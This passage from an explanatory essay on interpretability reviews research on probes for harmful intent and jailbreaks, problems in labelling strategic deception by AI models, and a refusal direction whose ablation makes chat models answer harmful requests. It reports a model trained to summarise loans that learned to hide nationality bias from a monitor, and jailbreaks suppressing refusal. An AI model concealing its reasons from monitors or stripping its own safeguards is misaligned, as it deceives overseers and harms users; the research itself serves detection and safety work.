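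In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this idea on prompts with harmful intent. The unfamiliar data were new jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training. *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, a set of notes on the work, reports that the autoencoder probes did worse than the linear probes, which it describes as nearly perfect. Partly because of this result, the team lowered the priority of basic research on sparse autoencoders.

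In an online discussion, one of the DeepMind researchers said that a small gap would have been acceptable, but that a clear gap meant the features had missed the right concepts. The researcher concluded that either harmful intent isn't a real concept for the model or the autoencoders were poor. Marks disagreed that the test shows much about autoencoders. He argued that even a perfect set of features might not produce a probe that generalises better, and that a fairer test would let people choose which features the probe may use, based on their understanding of them.

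Other comparisons have produced mixed results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found that autoencoder probes sometimes won on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of simpler methods did not consistently improve results. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) reports that autoencoder probes outperformed probes on raw activations when the researchers used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) tested whether probes could detect if a question was answerable. Linear probes did better on familiar kinds of data, but both methods transferred unevenly to other datasets.

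The success of linear probes shows that the activations contain information about harmful intent. It doesn't show that the model uses this information or has a single concept of harmful intent, because a probe can combine hundreds of weak clues. In the discussion that Marks joined, another commenter reported that directions from linear probes classified well but didn't work for steering or ablation, while directions computed as differences between average activations worked for both. So it remains unclear whether the label matches anything in the model, even when a probe classifies well.

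### What counts as deception

To check an explanation of deception, researchers need examples that are definitely deceptive and others that are definitely honest. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), also at Google DeepMind, argue that not enough such examples exist. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. A poker player bluffs strategically, but an opossum plays dead by instinct. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the opossum.

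It is often hard to tell which kind of deception a model is engaged in. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications and rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have planned to hide its reasons or just acquired a habit of writing that way. To find out, researchers would have to vary the situation and see whether the behaviour changes with what the monitor is likely to believe.

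Role-play makes dishonesty harder to label. In one test from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, a model plays a Secret Service agent who guards a facility under the White House and has to tell the president whether there has been a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely said that everything was secure, but also described its own posture and facial expression, as if it were writing a story. MASK would count this as dishonest, though the model may not have been trying to fool anyone. When the researchers asked Gemini what job the writer of such a prompt probably had, it often guessed AI safety researcher.

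A prompt can also change what a model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, it said it was. They found it so hard to talk Gemini out of this claim that they think the prompt had changed its belief, which would make the false statement honest rather than a lie.

Wrong labels can make a bad detector look good. Suppose a test for strategic deception contains 100 transcripts labelled as deceptive, but 70 of them are really role-play. A detector that flags only role-play would score 70%, even though it misses all 30 cases of strategic deception. A detector that flags only those 30 cases would score 30%.

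Smith and colleagues consider several ways around the problem. One is to look for any statement the model believes is false, but researchers would still have to establish what it believes and decide how to treat fiction. Another is to label responses using the model's chain of thought, which is reasonable when the model writes that it intends to deceive. But deceptive responses would be labelled honest if the chain of thought never mentioned the deception, and a detector trained on those labels might learn to recognise only written plans.

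Agreed examples are less scarce for emergent misalignment, where many answers are blatantly harmful. Even so, when Li and colleagues scored 200 answers by hand, their scores correlated only moderately with their automated judge's (about 0.6).

### Refusal and its simple handle

Refusal is much easier to recognise than deception, and it provides the best evidence that a broad behaviour can have a simple internal cause. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) computed a direction in each of several chat models from the difference between average activations, much as Soligo and colleagues later did for misalignment. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. When the researchers ablated the direction at every layer and token, the models refused far less often and gave unsafe answers. Adding the direction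 made them refuse harmless requests.

Later work confirmed that this direction has a strong effect but found that it isn't the only one. According to *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and co-authors (2025) found families of directions that can control refusal. Zhao and co-authors (2025) separated a direction for refusing from a direction for recognising harm. In their experiments, a jailbreak could stop a model from refusing a request even though the model still represented the request as harmful.

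*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal, including those made for safety and those made because the model lacks an ability. The categories had different directions, but steering with any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. This may be because some of the autoencoder features in the study are common to all kinds of refusal, while others affect the style of a particular kind.

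Different directions can have the same effect. Suppose a later layer triggers refusal based only on the first number of a two-number activation. The directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) have a cosine similarity of just 0.28, but adding 5 units of either raises the first number by 4. A researcher who found only one of them could turn refusal on and off, and might wrongly conclude that it was the only direction the model used.

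Refusal therefore shows that none of the four difficulties makes a broad behaviour impossible to control. A refusal can be as long as a harmful answer, and the requests that models refuse vary widely, yet one intervention works on most of them. This may be partly because refusing is a simple choice that safety training reinforces directly and that people can easily label. Nobody has found an equally reliable direction for strategic deception, and one would be hard to confirm without agreed examples of such deception.

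Such a direction partly explains a refusal, because it identifies a state the model passes through before refusing and lets researchers predict the effect of changing that state. This may be enough for a company that wants to detect or prevent a behaviour. But a user whose harmless question about medication was refused would want to know which words the model treated as a sign of danger, and why. The refusal direction doesn't show this, because it is the same for every request.
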